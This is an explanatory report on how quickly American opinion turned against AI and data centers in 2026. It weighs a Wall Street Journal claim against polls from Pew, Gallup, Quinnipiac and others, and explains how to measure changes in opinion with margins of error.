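# How fast US public opinion turned against AI in 2026, and which fears drove it

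## What the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026

American opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) grew more negative over the first half of the 2020s. Pollsters have asked about AI in general, the companies that build it and, more recently, data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Data centers use a lot of electricity and often water. By spring 2026, many of these polling questions drew wary or hostile answers, and American news outlets had begun to describe a backlash. It is harder to establish how quickly the backlash grew and which fears drove it.

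In "The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam", Amrith Ramkumar, Katherine Blunt and Lindsay Ellis of the Wall Street Journal made a bold claim about how fast public opinion had turned against AI. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article. Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026), a blog post with the same headline, quoted it on May 19, so the article appeared that day or shortly before. On April 30, IFP (2026), a news digest at New York University, had already carried a summary of a New York Times report on AI's critics.

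### Boos, blocked projects and three kinds of worry

The Journal's article opened with a graduation speech at the University of Arizona, where the crowd booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he said AI would bring a transformation "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before". Another graduation crowd had booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, that month when she called AI the next Industrial Revolution. *The anti AI rebellion surfacing in America* (Chugani) places her speech at the University of Central Florida. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a newsletter compilation of the evidence, includes a third speaker, the record executive Scott Borchetta, alongside them. The scenes spread widely, but they are weak evidence of national opinion because nobody surveyed the audiences, new graduates looking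 for work are not typical Americans, and a minority of a crowd can boo loudly.

The Journal had firmer evidence on data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 48 projects, worth about $156 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. Heatmap, a climate news outlet and data provider, counted a record 20 cancellations after local backlash in the first quarter of 2026. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members who had approved a $6 billion data center a week earlier. About 360,000 people had joined Facebook groups opposed to data centers, roughly four times the number in December, according to organizations fighting their construction.

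These counts record what organized opponents achieved, not what most people think. As Alberto points out, the $156 billion includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and the delayed projects may still be built. The number of cancellations also depends on how many data centers developers propose. The 360,000 people are about one in a thousand Americans.

The Journal also reported violence, which it called isolated. In April, according to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data center. Gibson found a note under the doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

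Ramkumar, Blunt and Ellis attributed the anger to three sets of concerns. Consumers resented jumps in energy prices that data centers had made worse, workers feared widespread job losses, and parents worried that AI would undermine education and harm children's mental health. The reporters gave no poll figures for any of these concerns. On energy, they cited thousands of sharply worded comments from the public to utility regulators, and on jobs, they cited a run of layoffs that executives had blamed on AI. They wrote little more about education or children's mental health.

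One of the Journal's interviews shows how hard it is to sort opponents by fear. Ndubisi Okoye, a muralist and advertising creative director in Detroit, had written to regulators against a contract to power a data center near Ann Arbor. He told the Journal that he objected to the environmental impact of data centers and also worried about his opportunities as an artist. Environmental impact is not on the list of three fears.

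Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), published the same month, also lists jobs and electricity rates, but it adds environmental damage and the further enrichment of the wealthy and leaves out children and schools. According to the summary at IFP, critics share the complaint that technology companies care most about cashing in and that the middle and working classes will bear the costs. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the backlash on "doomers", lingering anger at social media companies and negative coverage.

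### "All but unprecedented in its speed"

The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to "pollsters and historians", "the souring of public opinion is all but unprecedented in its speed". The article names no historian, and the only person it quotes in support is Gregory Ferenstein, who had recently conducted a poll with researchers at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. "I don't think I've ever seen something intensify this quickly," he said of the backlash.

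Ferenstein was describing only what he had seen himself, and he used the word "intensify". A backlash can intensify because more people join it, or because people who already disliked AI come to dislike it more strongly and act on it. The share of opponents in a poll has to rise only in the first case.

In Ferenstein's poll, 77% of technology founders wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as quickly as possible. About half of Republicans agreed, but only about 30% of Democrats did. These figures do not settle the matter. The article does not give the sample size, dates or question wording, and none of these appears to be public. Without them, readers cannot calculate the margin of error (the range around a result that would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples, counting only sampling error) or tell how Ferenstein and his colleagues found the founders they surveyed.

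Even if the figures are exactly right, they describe one moment and cannot show how opinion changed. The 30% of Democrats who wanted maximum acceleration could be a steep fall from 50% a year earlier, or almost no change from 28%. The poll does show that founders were far more eager than voters of either party. Somebody who likes AI but would prefer it to arrive at a moderate pace has no reason to agree with "as quickly as possible", so the other 70% of Democrats are not necessarily hostile to AI.

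Ferenstein has worked on this kind of comparison before. He co-wrote *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), which lists him as a freelance journalist, with David Broockman and Neil Malhotra, two political economists from Stanford. They surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, over 1,100 political donors and members of the public, and found that the entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalization but conservative on government regulation. Broockman and Malhotra told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that they had emailed more than 4,200 founders and chief executives, and that more than 600, or about one in seven, replied.

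The Journal does not name the researchers who ran the 2026 poll. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, which carries Malhotra's account of the earlier survey, places Broockman at Berkeley, so the same three people may have run both. But the earlier survey's methods cannot be used to fill in the details missing from the Journal's report.

Ferenstein had also seen an earlier wave of anger at the industry. He wrote about the founder survey in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, describing technology companies as "reeling from an extraordinary backlash" at a time when critics wanted to regulate Facebook as a utility and treat Google as a monopoly. That gave him something to compare 2026 with, though one earlier episode is a weak basis for calling anything unprecedented.

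### The other polls in the news

The Journal's reporters wrote that respondents had voiced concern "in one poll after another in recent weeks", and they were right about that. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that seven in ten opposed a local data center. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of descriptions of their feelings about AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Concern was also widespread among the 1,087 adults who gave spoken answers for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026).

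Gallup also surveyed people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% the year before to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the sample and dates.

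The table lists nine polls from that spring. "Not reported" in the last column means the published account has no earlier figure, though the pollster may have asked the question before. Where only a month appears, it is the month given for the poll in the news account or compilation.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Headline figure | Earlier reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup for the Walton Family Foundation | Feb. 24 to Mar. 4 | 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 | 22% say AI makes them excited | Yes: 36% in 2025 |
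| Gallup | Mar. 2 to 18 | 1,000 adults | 71% oppose an AI data center in their area | No: first time asked |
| NBC News | March | 1,000 registered voters | 57% say AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Not reported |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Mar. 30 | Adults nationwide | 7 in 10 expect AI to cut jobs | Yes, on harm to daily life and education |
| YouGov | Mar. 31 to Apr. 2 | 1,099 adult citizens | 54% feel cautious about advances in AI | Not reported |
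| Washington Post and Schar School | April | 1,101 registered voters in Virginia | 35% would be comfortable with a local data center | Yes: 69% in 2023 |
| Change Research | April | 2,702 registered voters | 65% oppose local data center construction | Yes: 26% in March 2025 |
| Politico and Public First | May | 2,035 adults | 43% say AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Not reported |
| The Economist and YouGov | May | Americans, number not reported | Over 70% say AI is advancing too quickly | Not reported |

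Only four of the nine polls in the table come with an earlier reading. Two of those four are about data centers, and one of these covers a single state. The Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation excludes everyone over 29. Quinnipiac is the only poll that compares the general views of adults of all ages with an earlier reading.

Readers also can't make up for this by lining up different polls by date. NBC News found in March that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and Politico and Public First found in May that 43% of adults did. Read as a trend, these results would show concern falling by 14 percentage points in two months, during the supposed revolt. The gap more likely reflects differences in sample and method, since about a quarter of the Politico respondents took neither side, compared with about a tenth of NBC's. Polls on the pace of AI differed even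 more. In the same Politico poll, Alberto notes, 44% said AI was developing too quickly, while The Economist and YouGov put the figure above 70% that month.

According to Axios's "hate wave" report, the share of the general public with negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. That is an average of five or six points a year, but two end points can't show whether most of the rise came in 2026 or earlier. Axios also noted that opinion worldwide had moved the other way, with the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

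### Four claims in one story

The Journal's account combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that hostility to AI is widespread. A single good poll can test that if it is clear what counts as hostility. Being cautious about AI, wanting it to slow down and opposing a data center next door are different attitudes. Attitudes also sometimes differ by party. In the company reputation rankings that Axios (2026) published with Harris on May 19, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024.

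The claim that hostility grew unusually fast is much stronger. Supporting it requires polls that repeat the same question, and a comparison with how quickly Americans have changed their minds about other things. Alberto went further than the Journal and wrote that the public had turned against AI faster than it had against nuclear power and wind farms, but he cited no polls on those earlier disputes. Opinion was apparently still shifting when the articles appeared. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).

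The Journal's reporters also called the growth of AI's salience, or its importance to people relative to other issues, "unprecedented." AI had gained importance faster than any other issue that Blue Rose Research (2026) tracked, but in January it still ranked 29th out of 39. The reporters also wrote that anger over AI had swayed election results, and Festus is a fair example. Alberto argued that no American election had yet been won or lost on AI and that the November midterms would be the first real test.

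The last claim, about causes, is the hardest to check. Asking people what worries them about AI shows which fears are common, but those fears may be old. If workers already expected mass layoffs in 2023, that expectation alone cannot explain why opinion shifted in 2026. A fear that turned people against AI should have grown before or alongside their hostility, and most among those who changed their minds.

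## How to measure the speed of a change in opinion

Speed is the size of a change divided by the time it took, so testing the claim that opinion soured unusually fast takes at least two measurements. The first step is to find a trend question, which a pollster has asked more than once in the same words and of the same kind of sample. The second is to check that the difference between the results is larger than chance would produce. The third is to divide that difference by the time between the surveys, and the fourth is to see whether other pollsters and other starting dates give a similar answer.

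A survey question from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization, is a good one to practice on. Respondents say whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

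### Do the two surveys match?

Pew first asked about this in 2021, but with a longer wording that described AI as "computer programs". The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, so that is the safer starting point. The polls being compared also have to cover the same population. All of Pew's figures describe adults, whereas many political pollsters interview only registered voters.

The kind of sample also matters. Pew uses a probability-based panel, a standing group of respondents recruited through random selection of addresses. It writes to households drawn from a Postal Service list and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. An opt-in panel consists of online volunteers, whose answers the pollster weights to resemble the population. If a pollster switches from one kind to the other partway through a series, the switch can look like a change of opinion. Pew's method has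 changed slightly, from entirely online surveys until mid-2024 to surveys that include some telephone interviews (126 of 3,488 in June 2026). However, both ends of each comparison used the same method.

The questions that come just before can also affect answers. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that in December 2022, respondents read a short definition of AI and reported how much they had heard about it before answering the question on concern. The 2025 survey used the same order. The published list for 2026 begins with the question on concern, so respondents that year may have answered it without that introduction. This difference is minor, but it may matter because the change in opinion from 2025 to 2026 is also small.

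### Is the change larger than chance?

A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage. A change between two polls has a wider margin, because both results contain chance error. The two errors seldom line up in the worst possible way, though, so simply adding the margins would overstate the uncertainty. For two independent samples, the formula is:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

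Franklin (2002), a political scientist, derives this in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* from the rule that the variances of independent estimates add up. When the two margins are equal, the margin for the change is 1.41 times either one. In an example from early 2007, President George W. Bush's approval fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 adults. The four-point fall was larger than each poll's margin of 3.1 points but slightly smaller than the margin for the change, which was about 4.2 points.

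For the recent rise in concern about AI, Pew Research Center (2025) reported a margin of error of 1.6 points for the first survey, and the margin for the second was 1.8. The margin for the change is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points, so the two-point rise is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. Both earlier surveys had a margin of 1.4 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) and *Methodology* (2023). The margin for the change between them is 2.0 points, so the 14-point rise is far larger than chance would explain.

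Because Pew rounds to whole percentages, the rise from 50% to 52% could have been anything from just over one point to just under three. A rise near the top of that range would exceed the 2.4-point margin. Pew did not detect a clear increase between 2025 and 2026, but its results don't rule one out.

Pew's margins of error already account for weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other respects. The results then depend more on the people with large weights, so the sample is only as precise as a smaller, unweighted one. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. They can estimate it as 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean, and the margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. In an example from *MOE*, Langer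 Research Associates' online calculator, a design effect of 1.5 reduces the precision of a 1,000-person sample to that of 667 people and widens the margin from 3.1 points to 3.8.

The same arithmetic reproduces the margin of error in one of YouGov's AI polls. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.599, which gives a design effect of 1.36. For 1,000 respondents, that effect widens the margin from 3.1 points to 3.6, the figure YouGov published.

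Weighting also explains why a much bigger sample can be only slightly more precise. Pew interviewed 11,201 people in 2023, more than three times as many as in 2026, yet the margin of error was only 0.4 points smaller. Without weighting, the 2023 margin would have been about 0.9 points instead of 1.4. That year Pew invited every active panelist, including members of groups it had deliberately over-recruited. In 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), it selected most panelists roughly in proportion to the population, so the sample probably needed less correction.

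Langer Research Associates warns that many published polls leave the design effect out of their margins of error. Readers can check by dividing 98 by the square root of the sample size. If the result equals the published margin, the pollster has probably ignored the effect of weighting.

### Points per year

The table completes the calculation, measuring time between the midpoints of the survey dates.

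| | Dec. 2022 to Aug. 2023 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Dec. 12 to 18, 2022: 38% | June 9 to 15, 2025: 50% |
| Second survey | July 31 to Aug. 6, 2023: 52% | June 22 to 28, 2026: 52% |
| Change | 14 points | 2 points |
| Margin for the change | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Time between midpoints | 231 days (0.63 years) | 378 days (1.03 years) |
| Change per year | 22 points | 1.9 points |
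| Range per year, allowing for the margin | 19 to 25 points | −0.4 to 4.3 points |

Concern rose more than ten times as fast in the first period as in the second. But the rate of 22 points a year is extrapolated from a 14-point rise that Pew measured over less than eight months. At that pace, concern would have reached about 75% by August 2024, when Pew found 51%.

Annualizing a short burst also makes comparisons with slower changes unfair, because an average over several years includes periods of little change. It increases the margin of error too, so a margin of 2.4 points on a three-month change becomes almost ten points a year. When a change took only a few months, as did the 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers that Annenberg found, it is better to report the points and the dates without annualizing.

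Another way to make a change sound faster is to quote the net swing, the change in the gap between two sides. In December 2022, 38% of adults were mainly concerned about AI and 15% mainly excited, a gap of 23 points. By summer 2023, the figures were 52% and 10%, a gap of 42. The net swing was therefore 19 points, although the concerned share rose by only 14. A net swing can be as much as twice the larger of the two sides' changes. It reaches that limit when everyone who changes sides moves directly from one to the other. A net swing also has a wider margin of error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a candidate whose lead grows from five points to eight in polls with three-point margins of error, where the margin for the three-point shift is eight points.

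### Other start dates and other pollsters

The choice of starting year can double the measured rate. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned was 42% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Concern therefore rose by 8.6 points a year measured from 2024, but by only 4.5 measured from 2023. Because an age group is a small part of any sample, the 2024 dip may have been chance, which would make the rise since then look too steep. It is safer to calculate the rate from every available starting date. Among adults of all ages, concern grew by about four points a year from December 2022 to June 2026, but did not grow at all from the summer of 2023.

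Other pollsters' results are a useful check as long as each pollster is compared with its own earlier results. Comparing Gallup's March figure for opposition to local data centers with Annenberg's summer figure would make opposition appear to fall ten points during months when Annenberg's own figure was rising.

Comparing answers to different questions can also hide a change in opinion. In June 2025, 57% of adults told Pew that AI's risks for society were high or very high. Nine months later, 57% of registered voters told NBC News that the risks outweighed the benefits. The match is a coincidence, because someone can think the risks are high without thinking they outweigh the benefits. Pew's 2025 report gave no earlier result for its question on risks, so its 57% can't show how fast opinion changed. The same is true of any question asked for the first time.

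Having several surveys also makes small changes easier to detect. According to Pew's guide to margins of error, a steady movement across a series of polls can be good evidence of a trend even if each step is within the margin. But about one result in 20 misses the true figure by more than its margin through chance alone. When dozens of polls on AI appear in a year, a few will show startling jumps for this reason.

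### Asking the same people again

When two surveys use separate samples, some of the difference between their results comes from who happened to be selected. A pollster can remove most of that by interviewing the same people twice and measuring how each person's answers changed. People who were worried the first time tend to be worried the second time, so much of the chance error is the same in both surveys and cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. If everyone answered both times and the correlation between their answers was 0.5, the margin of error for Pew's 2022-23 change would shrink from 2.0 points to 1.4.

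Pew's samples overlap. Of the 12,932 panelists it invited in summer 2023, all but 571 had joined before the December 2022 survey, and nearly nine in ten of those invited responded to each survey. The formula for independent samples therefore probably overstates the margin of error for the change between those two surveys. It may also overstate the margin for 2025-26, by an amount that depends on how many people took both surveys and how consistent their answers were.

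Interviewing the same people repeatedly also shows changes of opinion that cancel out in the totals. Concern rises by two points if 2% of people become worried, and also if 12% become worried while 10% stop worrying. The second case would mean that many people had not made up their minds.

This method's weakness is that people leave the panel. By 2023, only 1,494 of the 5,338 people who joined Pew's panel in 2014 were still active. Weighting can correct for the age or education of those who left, but not for attitudes that the pollster never measured. People who dislike technology might well tire of an online panel sooner, which would leave the panel friendlier to AI than the country is. Recruitment creates the same problem. Of the panelists invited in June 2026, 86% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined at an earlier stage. If the missing people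 differ from the rest by the same amount in both surveys, the error distorts the level of opinion in each survey but mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The first interview can also change respondents, because someone asked about AI may start to notice news about it and form an opinion they would not otherwise have had. Pollsters call this panel conditioning, and it would exaggerate a trend if it pushed people in the direction opinion was already moving. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested for it in Pew's panel. After a survey on news and media in November 2019, they asked 1,000 panelists no more questions on the subject for 11 months and invited 10,855 others to six more surveys about it. In August 2020 they surveyed both groups again, along with new recruits.

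The extra surveys did not make people more engaged. Of the panelists who had been asked repeatedly, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who had not. Amaya and colleagues think the repeatedly asked group had probably become more honest. A separate comparison suggested that joining the panel made people slightly more likely to register to vote. These results are reassuring, but they concern news habits and politics, where most adults have long-standing routines. Repeated surveys may more easily change opinions about a new technology.

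### Bogus respondents

All of these calculations assume that real people gave sincere answers. Pollsters who use opt-in panels can no longer take that for granted, as Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods and innovation, explained in the center's *Q&A* of May 12, 2026. Some respondents rush through surveys for the rewards without trying to answer truthfully, and AI now lets cheats do this on a large scale. In her example, someone running five AI accounts could make $30,000 a month from surveys that pay a dollar each. People cannot enroll themselves in Pew's panel or open several accounts, and members take fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat there would earn about $22.

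*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a made-up social media platform, and 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Removing that 18% eliminated most of the people who said yes to nearly everything. Keeping only respondents who could be matched to voter records made matters worse, because many honest people had declined to give their names.

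A constant share of bogus respondents distorts the level of opinion more than the trend. If 18% of a sample were bogus and answered the same way every year, a real ten-point rise would show up as about eight. A change in the bogus share is a greater danger because it can create a false trend. Suppose half of genuine respondents say yes to a question, and all of the bogus ones do. If the bogus share grows from 10% to 20%, the total rises from 55% to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. The direction of the error depends on the wording. People who say yes to everything would inflate measured worry if asked whether AI threatens jobs, and measured support if asked whether they would welcome a data center.

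This has already produced a false trend in Britain. YouGov polls for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, showed monthly churchgoing rising from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Christopher Lamb of CNN reported that the samples contained 19,101 and 13,146 adults, which gives a margin of error for the change of about 0.7 points before weighting, far smaller than the four-point rise. YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents in the 2024 survey to shift the main result by a few points, and the Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites a survey with random samples, in which the share of British adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same years.

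Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American pollsters' association as saying that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Researchers can still use such a margin to rule out changes that are too small to take seriously, but a change that exceeds it may not be real.

Kennedy said that opt-in polls can come close to probability-based polls on the opinions of all adults, but do badly on young adults and rare behaviors. She added that random recruitment does not make up for poor weighting. YouGov's three-year rise in negative views of AI is among the general public, so it counts as some evidence. A similar jump among people under 30 in an opt-in panel would need confirmation from a random sample before anyone calculated its speed.

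## Views of AI in general, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center and Gallup have both asked Americans about AI in general for several years, and their results seem to disagree. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, jumped to 52% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and was 52% again in 2026. Gallup, with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said it did more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. By Pew's measure, opinion soured almost three years before the Wall Street Journal's article and then hardly moved, while by Gallup's, Americans warmed to AI between 2023 and 2025 and became more negative again in 2026.

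### The choice of starting year

Two other pollsters have each asked a general question about AI more than once, and their results look more like Gallup's. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Napolitan News Service (2025), whose polls RMG Research conducts, asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. The table shows the negative answers to all four questions.

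| Pollster | Negative answer | Readings | Change since first reading | Change since first 2025 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% (Dec. 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) | +14 points | +2 points |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | −1 point | +8 points |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (Apr. 2025), 55% (Mar. 2026) | +11 points | +11 points |
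| Napolitan News Service | Bad for America | 34% (June 2023), 28% (July 2025), 40% (Dec. 2025) | +6 points | +12 points |

Opinion appears to have soured dramatically if the comparison starts with Pew's 2022 survey or Gallup's 2025 survey, but starting both series in 2023 gives changes of zero and minus one point. Gallup's series begins after Pew's big jump, so it can't show whether belief in AI's harm also rose in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If it did, Gallup's low reading of that belief in 2025 may have been a pause in a longer decline in AI's reputation.

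Different starting years can't explain all of the differences between the polls, though. Gallup, Quinnipiac and Napolitan all recorded increases of 8 to 12 points over a year or less, while Pew recorded an increase of two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within the margin of error for the change. Napolitan's last two surveys fall entirely within Pew's 12 months, and so does most of the time between Quinnipiac's two surveys.

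The polls probably differ because their questions measure different things. Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, while the other three ask people to judge AI's effects. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would still give Pew the same answer, however much their dislike grew. But they could have told Gallup in 2025 that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and in 2026 that it did more harm. In 2025 half of adults were more concerned than excited but fewer than a third thought AI did more harm than good, which left room for many people to change their answer in this way. By 2026 the gap between those two shares had narrowed from 19 points to 13.

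If that is right, much of the recent change is worried people becoming more negative, which would fit Ferenstein's remark that the backlash had intensified. This is an inference, because Pew and Gallup surveyed different samples.

In Napolitan's polls, negative answers rose 12 points between July and December 2025, well before the graduation speeches and the Journal's article. The share who called AI good fell from 48% to 41% over the same period. Together, these changes cut AI's net rating by 19 points, from 20 points in its favor to one. Napolitan has only three readings, and it polled registered voters, not the whole public. Still, the fall and later rise in negative answers match Gallup's closely enough that neither series is easy to dismiss as a fluke.

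### When respondents can answer "both"

In October 2026, 42% of Americans called AI good for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In Gallup's survey the same year, only 9% thought AI did more good than harm. These results are compatible because almost everyone in the ABC poll called AI either good or bad for society, whereas 52% of Gallup's respondents said it does equal amounts of harm and good.

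Between February 27 and March 3, NBC News (2026) asked the same 1,000 registered voters about AI in two ways, which amounts to a small test of this effect. When voters rated their feelings toward AI on a scale with a neutral point, 26% were positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. Later in the interview, they had to say whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks or the other way around, and only 2% volunteered that it was a little of both. Without the neutral option, the negative share rose 11 points to 57% and the positive share rose eight points to 34%, but the gap between them barely changed, from 20 points to 23.

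The next table puts seven questions from 2026 in order of how many people gave a middle answer.

| Pollster | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| NBC News, March | Feelings toward AI | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| YouGov, April | Effects on society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
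| NBC News, March | Risks or benefits | 57% | 2% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | None reported | 42% |

Across the seven questions, the positive share rises from 9% to 42% as the middle group shrinks. The questions also differ in subject, so the middle answer can't explain all of the variation. But the gap between "only 9% think AI does more good" and "42% think AI is good for society" mostly reflects differences between the two questionnaires. Negative answers outnumber positive ones on all seven.

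Changes in the middle answers suggest that most of the new critics previously had mixed feelings about AI. When Pew's "more concerned" share rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the "equally concerned and excited" share fell by ten and the "more excited" share by five, so people with mixed feelings accounted for about two-thirds of the net shift. Few enthusiasts could change their minds, since only 15% of adults were mainly excited in 2022. Gallup's middle group also shrank in 2026, while the share who saw more good than harm fell only slightly.

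Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, but the share of people who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. So up to seven points of the 11-point rise in the "more harm" share could have come from people who had no opinion in 2025 and then formed a negative one. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, which is still a large shift.

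On NBC's feelings scale, AI's net rating of −20 put it between Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), at −18, and the Democratic Party, at −22. But voters' dislike of AI was much milder than their dislike of ICE. Only 22% felt *very* negative about AI, compared with 47% for ICE, and 27% were neutral about AI, compared with 6% for ICE. NBC's results list no earlier reading for AI on either question, so they can't show how quickly that dislike developed.

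### Curiosity and other feelings

When YouGov gave adult citizens a list of feelings about AI in spring 2026, 31% chose "curious". It ranked fourth, after "cautious", "concerned" and "skeptical" (38%), and ahead of "hopeful" and "scared" (23% each), "impressed" (21%) and "excited" (16%). Only 11% said they were indifferent.

Curiosity about AI was therefore roughly twice as common as excitement. A single measurement can't show whether curiosity has declined. A rise in concern would not show a decline in curiosity either, because respondents could select as many feelings as they liked and people are often curious about things that worry them.

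In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both excited and concerned. People answering Pew's question have to pick the stronger feeling or choose "equally".

Axios reported that negative views of AI's effects rose about 16 points over three years in YouGov's polling, the steepest long-run change in this group of polls apart from Pew's early jump. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that a month later, 51% of respondents to a poll by The Economist and YouGov were pessimistic about those effects, and 25% were optimistic. The five-point difference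 between these questions is nearly a third of the three-year rise, so it is important to check that both ends of the rise come from the same question before relying on it.

### Young adults moved the most

The share of all US adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but the shares within age groups have changed more. The table shows these shares by age group, and its last row gives Gallup's "more harm than good" figures for young adults.

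| Age group and pollster | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29, Pew Research Center | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49, Pew Research Center | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64, Pew Research Center | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over, Pew Research Center | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| 18 to 29, Gallup | No survey listed | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

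Pew's national figure for concern about AI has been flat since 2023, although concern has changed considerably within some age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Roughly a fifth of American adults are under 30 and a little under a quarter are 50 to 64, so the two changes would nearly cancel out, with the first adding about 2.6 points to the national figure and the second subtracting about 2.9.

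The evidence on young adults is strong because two separate series agree closely. Both fell three points from 2023 to 2024. Pew's then rose eight points and another eight, while Gallup's rose nine and then 11. If the 2024 dip was due to chance, it might exaggerate the increase since then, but the increase from 2023 is still 13 points in Pew's series and 17 in Gallup's. Both pollsters recruit respondents at random, which matters because opt-in panels are unreliable for young adults.

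Young adults have also become less excited about AI. In 2021, 25% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more excited than concerned, the highest share of any age group. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11%, about the same as among people in their 30s and 40s.

About a quarter of the under-30 group was replaced between Pew's 2023 survey and 2026. People aged 18 to 20 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey, and those who were 27 to 29 in 2023 had left the group. For this turnover alone to produce Pew's 13-point rise in concern, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people who aged out. Such a gap between groups born about 12 years apart is hard to believe, so a large share of the rise must come from individuals changing their minds.

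The decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 is less certain. Pew has found it in three successive surveys, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But Gallup reports that negative views increased in every age group, with the largest rise, 11 points, among young adults. The two pollsters agree about young adults but disagree about older adults, which helps explain why their national figures moved so differently after 2025.

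In Gallup's survey for the Walton Family Foundation, excitement about AI fell 14 points in a year, to 22%, while the share who said AI made them angry rose nine points, to 31%. The survey includes teenagers too young for Pew's adult surveys, so it extends the finding to slightly younger people.

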